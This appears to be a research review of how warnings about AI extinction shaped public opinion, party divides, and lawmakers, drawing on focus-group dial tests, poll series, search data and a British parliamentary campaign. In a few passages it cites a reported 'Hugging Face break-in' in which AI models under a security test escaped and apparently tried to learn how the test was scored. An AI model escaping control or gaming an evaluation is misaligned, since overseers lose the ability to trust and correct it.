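1. Present harms, such as job loss, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging danger, with the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
3. Future catastrophe. People might use AI to cause mass harm or to control others, and finally AI might threaten humans by itself.
4. Specific government rules.

The idea is that listeners who recognize the first harms will trust the speaker about the later ones. The incident then connects the familiar harms to the unfamiliar ones because it is real and strange. The possibility that AI itself might threaten humanity comes just before the rules, whereas the Center for AI Safety's statement began with it.

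### What caused the change between rounds?

The Hugging Face story plausibly explains the better reception in August. An escape that has already happened is harder to dismiss as speculation than a warning that AI might one day escape control. Dials record reactions sentence by sentence, so the researchers could see which part of the script people responded to.

But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made listeners more receptive by raising their objection before they could. Several participants then brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The second version also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. People who liked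 the beginning of the script more may have been more willing to accept the rest.

Engagious calls the new story's effect "sizable" but does not publish scores or the number of participants. Focus groups are usually small, so the August groups could have been more worried about AI to begin with. For example, suppose each round had 20 conservatives, and five found catastrophe plausible in July compared with 11 in August. The share would have risen from 25 to 55 percent, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

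A high dial score may not last either. *UK Compass*, which also surveyed 2,774 adults, dial-tested five policy messages in Britain on a scale from 0 to 100. Hopeful messages that named nobody responsible did well in the moment but "collapsed on reflection". The messages that did best named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. The Hugging Face story has a specific actor and a tangible consequence, and Engagious' script ends with a clear remedy, which may also have helped the message.

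The benefit of the recommended order is less certain than the benefit of including the incident. Engagious expected before the first round that the script should start with present harms, and it describes no script that started with anything else. The result shows that a script in this order was well received, but not that another order would have done worse. To test this, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same sentences in different orders. They could also vary whether the script includes the incident and whether it mentions science fiction, to separate the effects of those two changes.

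The script also had weak competition. Engagious's opposing script promised dramatic improvements in health, food and the economy, and many participants didn't believe it. None of the arguments the company lists from that script addresses the Hugging Face story. An opponent might say that the models were in a security test, that nobody was hurt, or that companies will learn from the mistake. Given AI Impacts' experience with printed counterarguments, the new script might not hold up against such a reply.

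Campaigners who use the incident also need to keep its details up to date. Platformer described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded on 26 August, after the second round, that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The later version is still alarming, but opponents can easily correct a speaker who repeats the earlier one.

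### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious lists these rules in its recommended script:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
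- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

Several of these rules would help prevent a catastrophe, so a campaigner may win them without convincing anyone that a catastrophe is likely. That would weaken the case for including stage three. Including it could still make people care more about the rules or support stricter ones, such as a pause, but Engagious reports no test of either effect. The general popularity of such rules may also explain the result. When nearly everyone supports a rule, as with the off switch in the AI Policy Institute's poll, support can't be much higher among people who fear catastrophe than among those who don't.

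Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them still supported a binding international agreement, so their fear of a Chinese lead did not necessarily mean they supported an AI race.

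### Why conservatives may not trust the executives

Engagious does not explain why the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed with conservatives. Blue Rose's research for America Is All In offers some evidence that the reason is not greater distrust of technology companies among conservatives than among liberals. Blue Rose asked people which of two groups, such as governors, parties or companies, they trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centers. Trump voters picked big technology companies 27 percent of the time and Harris voters 26 percent. Trust in companies on data centers may not carry over to warnings about catastrophe, however.

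Another possibility is that many people don't know who the executives are. In December 2025, 79 percent of Americans told Blue Rose Research that they hadn't heard enough about Anthropic, Amodei's company, to have an opinion of it. A warning from an unfamiliar executive has little authority. Listeners may also find it strange that someone would keep building a technology he considers so dangerous, and decide that the warning is advertising. That suspicion should put off liberals too, so it explains the difference between the groups only if conservatives are more inclined to it.

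Or conservatives may have rejected the claim itself, whoever made it. For the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone tried to separate the message from its source by showing voters quotations from five public figures without naming them. The institute campaigns against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It concentrated its sample on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, alongside a national sample.

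| Source, hidden from voters | Claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The country should cut red tape so its AI companies win | 35% |
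| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Moral and economic criticism of AI can evidently appeal to voters without a famous name attached. Only 18 percent disagreed with Altman's optimistic claim, which suggests that an opposing script more modest than Engagious' could do reasonably well. But none of the quotations is about extinction, and because everyone saw them without names, the results can't show how much a name helps or hurts.

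An experiment could show conservatives the same warning about catastrophe, randomly attributed to Altman, Hawley, a general, a pastor or nobody. If only Altman's version failed, the messenger would be the problem. If every version failed, campaigners would need a different argument, and the Hugging Face story would be an obvious one to try. AI Impacts found that an argument from expert opinion did poorly even among ordinary Americans, so replacing one authority with another may not be enough.

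### Conversations on the doorstep and in the park

Canvassers' reports illustrate how some of these messages sound in conversation, but they can't measure the messages' effect. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate, describes having four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. The volunteer counted a conversation as persuasive if they judged that the voter had become at least 15 percent more likely to support Bores. These conversations were only with voters who had stopped to talk, and there was no comparison with conversations about another topic.

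The volunteer used phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and avoided telling people that everyone would die soon, believing this would demotivate them. A commenter objected that ordinary people may take "loss of control" to mean that they can't influence how governments and employers use AI. If so, a voter and a canvasser could agree with each other while worrying about different things.

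The wording of a question can also distort the answers. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, three friends questioned 101 people in New York and New Jersey, at their doors and in parks. One question asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some people who hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they remembered "more powerful AI" and forgot "limits". The interviewers ended up saying the phrase twice, but an online survey has no interviewer to notice such a mistake.

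## Whether public opinion moved or split by party after 2023

An experiment measures how readers respond within minutes of seeing a message. To learn whether public opinion in a country changed after the 2023 warnings, we need polls that asked the same question in the same words over several years. Such polls are scarce. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI cover only a single point in time.

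Two American poll series are the most useful. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the YouGov figures come from YouGov (2023) and later YouGov polls, one reported by the marketing site MarketingProfs.

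| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | | 37% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | | 38% |
| 22 March 2023 | *Pause letter* | *Pause letter* |
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | |
| 30 May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | *Statement on AI Risk* |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | 52% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | |
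| 12–18 August 2024 | | 51% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | | 50% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | |
| 22–28 June 2026 | | 52% |

### Fear of extinction fell, then recovered

YouGov first measured concern at 46 percent, 12 days after the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety released its statement eight weeks after that poll, but concern did not rise. It was 43 percent in November 2023, when YouGov asked 1,989 adults, and 36 percent about a year later. The first drop may be partly chance, but the total fall of 10 points is too large to be explained by chance.

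On this question, the statement produced no lasting rise in fear. However, the starting point may have been unusually high because the pause letter was still in the news and might have frightened people for a few weeks. The later fall could then be a return to normal, but there is no YouGov reading from before the letter to check this against.

The format of the polls may also have affected the results. In April 2023 the question was the last of three that YouGov asked 20,810 people. The figures for late 2024 and June 2025 come from surveys of about 1,100 people that also covered topics such as jobs. Someone who has just rated several more immediate dangers might report less concern about extinction.

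The rise from 37 to 43 percent in the spring of 2025 is less open to this objection, but the June sample was small. If the March sample was about the same size, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in 25. Other worries rose too. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively went from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and lost creativity each rose by about 5 points. People were apparently becoming more negative about AI in general, so the rise need not have come from a warning about extinction.

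In 2016, long before the warnings, YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 5 percent chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point increase after six years of tracking. This is the best sign in any of these series that more people began to associate AI with extinction that year. But the British public had encountered both ChatGPT and the warnings by then, and the series can't separate their effects.

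### General concern rose once

The only large shift in Pew's series came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 percent. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

Both warnings came during those eight months, and so did most people's first encounter with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the December poll. A Pew poll from early March 2023, before the warnings, would have made it much easier to separate their effects. If concern had already reached 50 percent by then, the warnings could have added very little.

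Rethink Priorities came closer to isolating the statement's effect, because it asked the same question about daily worry before and after the statement. In April 2023, 72 percent worried little or not at all, compared with 68 percent in June. This four-point drop is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to Pew's 14-point change.

Although the overall trend was flat after 2023, Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports large changes by age.

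| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Concern rose in every age group between 2021 and 2023. Since then it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These shifts don't show in the national figure, which has barely changed in three years.

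Expectations about jobs have changed more than general concern. In McClain and Park's figures, the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Yet workers' fears for their own jobs hardly changed, at least until mid-2025. In YouGov's polls, 35 percent of workers worried about losing their job or some hours to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025.

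### What people searched for

Search data can measure people's interest in a subject without a pollster raising it first. Trippenbach and colleagues found little interest in "AI extinction" in Google searches after the two warnings, and interest stayed low after the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots, especially the death of Adam Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that a concrete, tragic story can interest people in regulation when a warning about the whole species does not.

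The timing supports them, but it is a single episode. The suicide stories are a more likely cause than American students returning to school in late August and looking up essay topics, because searches had stayed near zero in earlier Augusts. Journalists were also writing about new rules in response to those stories, and some people may have searched for the rules they had just read about.

The low numbers for "AI extinction" are harder to interpret. Google's public tool shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, not the number of people searching. If one phrase peaks at 100 and another gets a fiftieth as many searches, the second appears as a 2, even if tens of thousands of people searched for it. Worried people may also type something else, such as "will AI kill us". The search data are therefore reasonable evidence that the 2023 warnings did not lead large numbers of people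 to search for more information, but they are weak evidence of what people believed.

### The parties changed places

In 2023, Republicans were at least as worried about AI as Democrats. The AI Policy Institute's original announcement of a widely quoted poll from that year gives the share of voters who agreed that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's existence, a weak claim, as 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans. The institute put the margin of error at 3.3 points for the whole sample, and it is larger for each party, so the 3-point gap is no evidence of any difference between them.

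Other polls from 2023 did find a partisan gap. In May, before the statement, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI threatened civilization. Business Insider reports that 70 percent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 said yes, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's voters. Pew found a similar difference that summer on its question about concern and excitement.

This difference existed before the warnings. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that in both 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the gap had disappeared. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that since 2023, concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen from 46 to 51 percent among Democrats.

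A University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025 also found little difference between the parties. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents considered AI risky for society. These figures include people who chose "somewhat risky", the middle of five answers. Without them, the shares fall to 47, 49 and 50 percent, which are still close across parties. The question did not mention extinction, so someone worried only about cheating in schools could answer that AI is very risky.

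In 2026 Democrats became the more worried party. Early that year, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

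Public First's September poll for Politico found a smaller gap. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian news report, says that 70 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The figures in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) add up to 72 and 61 percent, perhaps because of rounding. On both the left and the right, 17 percent thought destruction almost certain. They differed mainly on "significant risk", which 26 percent of the left and 17 percent of the right chose.

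The table lists the party results in order of date. Some polls grouped people by vote or ideology instead of party.

| Date | Question | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI threatens civilization | 60% | 70% | Reuters/Ipsos, in Business Insider |
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | AI Policy Institute |
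| July–August 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | Pew Research Center |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| October 2025 | AI at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | Eom and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end humanity | 46% | 37% | YouGov |
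| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70–72% | 61% | Politico, in Interfax and The Blaze |
| September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | YouGov |

Only the Pew and YouGov rows with matching questions measure change directly. In Pew's series, Republicans went from 13 points more worried than Democrats to 1 point less worried. In YouGov's series, conservatives went from 3 points more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried. Worry among liberals rose 19 points, far too much to be chance even if each poll included only 300 liberals.

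The two YouGov polls were about three years apart, and opinion did not change steadily between them. National concern fell to 36 percent in late 2024, so conservatives may have become less worried and then more worried again. Who belongs to each group may also have changed. If some people who distrust technology stopped calling themselves conservative and began calling themselves liberal, the gap would widen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Ruling this out would take a study that follows the same people for several years.

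### Shared worry, different views of government

No pollster in these sources has repeated the same question about regulation since 2023, so the current party gap is easier to establish than its growth. AI Impacts reviewed polls from early 2023 and found similar support for regulation among Democrats and Republicans. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats favored regulation more even then, but it found no party difference on pausing AI research.

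By early 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on at least one question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. ScienceBlog reports that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. About four months earlier, the Wisconsin survey had found almost no difference between the parties in perceived risk.

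Personal experience of AI is an unlikely explanation, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Democrats and Republicans used AI about equally often. The question itself is a better explanation, because "the government" in 2026 meant the Trump administration, and a Democrat who says it has done too little may be criticizing the president as much as asking for new rules. Tech Brew reports that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in 2025.

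Using 2023 survey data from the Sentience Institute, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulating AI. Democrats now seem keener on regulation than Republicans, although the reverse should be true if trust alone determined support.

Respondents to the Wisconsin survey answered questions about both AI risk and the role of government. Democrats and Republicans saw equal risk, but 54 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. For industry funding, the figures were 57 and 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The parties may disagree more about how active the federal government should be than about AI.

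Politico's September poll found that 58 percent of people on the left and 44 percent on the right supported a pause in AI development. This 14-point gap is slightly larger than the roughly 10-point gap in perceived risk, but with perhaps 700 people on each side, the poll is too small to show that the parties differ more on policy than on risk. People on the right were almost evenly split, with 40 percent wanting development to continue, compared with 28 percent on the left.

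The AI Policy Institute's polls from 2023 and 2026 do not establish that support for regulation rose, because the questions and the groups of voters surveyed were different. In July 2023, 56 percent of voters supported a federal agency for AI, 14 percent opposed one and 30 percent were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. In early 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 81 percent of voters in competitive states and districts preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. "Guardrails" can mean almost anything, so a voter could favor them and still oppose a federal agency.

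### The warnings of September 2026

The extinction frame reached its largest audience in September 2026. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

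Public First began its poll for Politico on 13 September, in the middle of this coverage, and the Economist/YouGov poll ran from 18 to 21 September. Both polls measured opinion after the warnings, so measuring a change requires a comparable poll from before them.

| | Before September | September | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 27% of registered voters call it likely (The Argument, May–June) | 37% of adults see a significant risk or near-certainty (Politico) | Answer options and sample |
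| Concern | 80% concerned about AI in general (Quinnipiac University (2026), March) | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Subject of the question |

The questions differ too much for either row to measure change. The first row shows an apparent rise of 10 points and the second an apparent fall of 7.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race offers the best available comparison because its wording did not change. In 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. If liberals are 30 percent of adults and conservatives are a third, national concern was above the 43 percent of June 2025 unless fewer than about 27 percent of everyone else were concerned. National concern has therefore probably risen since June 2025, and it may have passed the 46 percent of April 2023. But the last two polls were more than a year apart,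 and the newer one was taken so close to the September warnings that nobody can tell how much of the rise came before them.

Pollsters could still learn more by repeating questions they asked in summer 2026. Pew's June poll and The Argument's poll from a few weeks earlier would make good baselines.

### Why a trend cannot isolate the warnings

Other events between two polls can hide the effect of a warning as well as exaggerate it. If the 2023 warnings made 6 percent of Americans more concerned than excited, but pleasant experiences with chatbots made another 6 percent less concerned, Pew's line would be flat. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the warnings had failed.

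The spread of chatbots may have been pushing concern about AI down. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 percent of people who used AI every week expected it to be good for society, compared with 26 percent of all adults. The spread of chatbots would have this effect if using AI makes people like it, but not if people use AI because they already like it, and which is true can't be determined from a simple poll.

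A presidential election, a new administration, layoffs, the chatbot suicides and the Hugging Face break-in also happened between the first and last polls. The existing polls are months apart, but pollsters could narrow down the causes by asking the same question every day, because a sudden jump on the day of a warning would be hard to attribute to layoffs.

### Would a backlash look like this?

If the 2023 warnings had put people off, concern about extinction should have fallen afterward, most among people who had heard a lot about it. Support for regulation might have fallen too.

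Concern fell by 10 points in 20 months. People forgetting the news would produce the same decline as people rejecting the warnings, but the recovery in 2025 fits forgetting better. Someone who has decided that extinction talk is nonsense is unlikely to become more worried because of deepfakes. At the low point in late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall. They had presumably heard more about extinction than most people, though worried people may also read more about AI. Pew's measure of general concern stayed level throughout, so the public did not become more relaxed about the technology. These results don't rule out a backlash among a small group, but there is no clear sign of a national one.

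Pew's party gap had closed by June 2025, two years after the 2023 warnings, because Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more worried. If both kept moving in those directions, they would produce the gap that other polls found in 2026, so polarization may have been under way before it was visible. This is still not evidence that the warnings were the cause, because if they had polarized the public, the gap should have begun to widen soon after them.

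In YouGov's series, the gap opened because liberals became more afraid, while conservatives ended almost where they had started. We would not expect this pattern if extinction messages had alienated conservatives.

The party gap also extends to questions other than extinction. The Washington Times (2026) describes an Axios Harris poll on company reputations in which Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024. Two years later, Republicans had become more positive, and hardly any Democrats viewed the companies favorably. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Warnings about extinction would not obviously change views on AI's environmental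 effects. A president who promotes AI and is friendly with its companies could affect all of these opinions by reassuring his supporters and alarming his opponents.

The other countries in Politico's September poll support this explanation. Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and 45 to 51 percent in each supported a pause. A Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), says that supporters of different parties shared this caution, especially in Europe and Canada, and that political differences were more visible in the United States. The same warnings reached other countries, so if the warnings themselves divided left from right, Germany and Spain should be similarly divided. The comparison would be stronger with polls from before 2025 in all six countries, since Americans were already more divided than many Europeans on other subjects.

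## How officials, legislators and experts responded

Politicians can do far more about AI than most voters can, but researchers have studied them much less. The best evidence comes from two surveys of local American officials, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, and from an experiment in which researchers emailed state legislators about AI in 2021. No known study has randomly assigned an extinction message to politicians, their staff or civil servants. Most of the other evidence comes from campaigners and critics describing their own work or motives.

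### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew a separate random sample for each survey and received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The main questions were the same both times.

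| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, too much to be chance. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. Judging by the raw percentages, chance would produce a drop that large less than one time in a hundred. But the drop was not statistically significant in the researchers' own model, which used the full range of answers and controlled for other differences. Either way, Republican officials moved toward regulation. If the extinction warnings put some of them off, something else more than offset that effect.

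The officials also became much more pessimistic about AI's long-term effect, but their views of particular consequences seemed stable. The researchers asked about 17 outcomes between 2025 and 2050, such as surveillance, job numbers and war between great powers, and their main analysis found no significant change in the officials' views on any of them.

The 17 questions did not cover extinction, so officials may have begun to worry about a catastrophe that the survey left out. The main analysis may also have missed a shift in opinion. Each official answered only ten of the 17 questions, which makes small changes harder to detect, and the analysis counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer. When the researchers instead estimated what officials who gave that answer might have said, the 2023 results were significantly more pessimistic on combined measures of AI's benefits and of its harms beyond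 the local community. Officials also explained their long-term answers in their own words, so counting how many mentioned extinction or loss of control in each year would show whether the warnings had reached them.

A small experiment in the surveys tested whether officials become gloomier when they think about the distant future. A randomly selected group first read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. They rated AI's long-term effect 0.12 points more positively on a five-point scale than the others did (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27). The prompt contained no warning, so the result is only weak evidence of how officials would react to one.

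The surveys can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. The pause letter appeared between the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May 2023, while officials were still answering the second. Researchers could better isolate the statement's effect by comparing officials who answered just before 30 May with those who answered just after, since both groups had known about ChatGPT for months. Late respondents may differ from early ones, but that is a smaller problem than those created by comparing one year with another.

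Like the public in the later Wisconsin survey, Democratic and Republican officials disagreed more about policy than about what AI would do. Their views may not have been firm, since 52 percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and only 30 percent felt adequately informed. The second survey is more than three years old and predates the change in public opinion that left Democrats more worried than Republicans. Officials' views may have changed in the same way.

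### Six emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send each office one of six emails at random. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. Their article *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

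The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link for more information, registered for a webinar or attended it. Emails with stories raised engagement by 34 percent compared with the background emails, and emails with expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two worked equally well. Legislators also responded as much to emails about ethics as to emails about competition, regardless of party.

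These are relative increases, so readers can't tell from them how many offices responded. If 10 percent of offices engaged with the background emails, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to 13.4 percent. If only 1 percent engaged, the same increase would bring the figure to 1.34 percent, or about one more office in every 300.

The experiment did not test an extinction message, and it measured attention rather than persuasion. An email titled "AI could kill everyone" might get the most clicks but the least support. The result is still relevant to the national-security frame. Samm Sacks's remark that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington implies that a message about competition should have beaten one about ethics. The competition message did not do better, though state legislators have much less to do with China than members of Congress do.

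Repeating the experiment with an email about extinction would be a cheap way to fill the gap. The researchers would also need to measure something closer to a decision, such as whether the legislator later sponsored or voted for an AI bill. The 2021 results may no longer hold even for the original messages, since legislators now hear about AI often.

### Why state lawmakers stopped agreeing

The same team emailed legislators again in December 2021 with a survey. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators responded, under 2 percent, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines their answers with studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed. Both the survey and the laws indicate that Democrats and Republicans often cooperated on AI before 2023.

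Jacobson and colleagues think this worked because AI was not yet a partisan issue. Legislators could treat it as a question of insurance pricing or self-driving cars and avoid subjects on which the parties had fixed positions. Later, AI became tied to those subjects, lobbying became better organized, and legislators moved from easy early agreements to disputes over stricter rules.

This explanation doesn't require extinction warnings, but they could have contributed to partisan conflict, because the researchers also list competing definitions of the problem as a cause. A lawmaker who sees AI as a threat to the species will want different laws from one who sees it as a way to beat China. The case studies cover laws from 2019 to 2022, so they can't show whether the warnings had this effect.

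### Briefing British parliamentarians on extinction

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has tried the extinction frame on more politicians than anyone else, though not in an experiment. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, describes meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Roughly a third of the lawmakers came from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three lawmakers agreed to support the campaign publicly.

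The forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate applies to 160 people, meetings led to about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from politicians who signed before a briefing or without one.

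García Martínez advises against opening with the unsupported claim that AI could cause extinction, because a lawmaker will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. ControlAI instead quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement and shows lawmakers the list of signatories. Some remark on names they recognize, such as Bill Gates. Some lawmakers object that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. ControlAI replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same.

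In Engagious' dial tests, naming executives who had warned of catastrophe did not convince conservatives. ControlAI's experience may differ because a lawmaker in a meeting can raise the objection about investment and hear an answer, or because Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are scientists, not executives. The lawmakers who accepted a 45-minute meeting may also have already been open to persuasion.

### What the supporters signed

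A signature is weaker evidence for the extinction frame than it looks. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three parts:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority.
- Specialized AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

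The part of the statement about extinction reports what other people have said, so a politician who doubts the danger could truthfully agree that they said it. The statement's direct claim is about security. A Labour politician might sign mainly to hold the government to its promise, and an opposition politician might sign to embarrass it. According to García Martínez, ControlAI was told at the outset that no lawmaker would ever support such strong wording. The signatures show that this prediction was wrong, but not which part of the wording attracted people.

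Supporters also make public arguments that don't depend on believing AI could cause extinction. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who speaks for the campaign, made one about national independence. She told Fortune (2026) that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese AI models and needs to keep "even a tiny stake" in developing the technology.

The sign-up rates have no comparison group. ControlAI might have won more or fewer supporters by opening with cyberattacks or job loss. It also improved its pitch and gained well-known supporters over time, so the rise from one in three to nearly one in two doesn't mean that lawmakers became more receptive to warnings about extinction. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 percent of a pitch fixed and using the rest to try new ideas. ControlAI could test opening arguments by choosing one at random for each meeting and counting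 the signatures. With 80 meetings for each of two openings, it could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, but that would still be more informative than the current record.

### How fast the campaign grew

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Their total also combines three kinds of politician, while some of the other campaigns recruited only members of the Commons. The ranking changes when we count members of Parliament (MPs) alone. About 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs.

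| Campaign | MPs | Duration | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| ControlAI | 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |

By this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as one of the three campaigns and much slower than the other two. It had a harder task, because climate change and Europe were already familiar subjects, and signing the Big Ask's parliamentary motion committed an MP to little. It also had only about three people working on Parliament. Its record is good evidence that a campaign can talk about extinction and still win MPs' support, but it doesn't show that talking about extinction helped.

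### From signatures to laws

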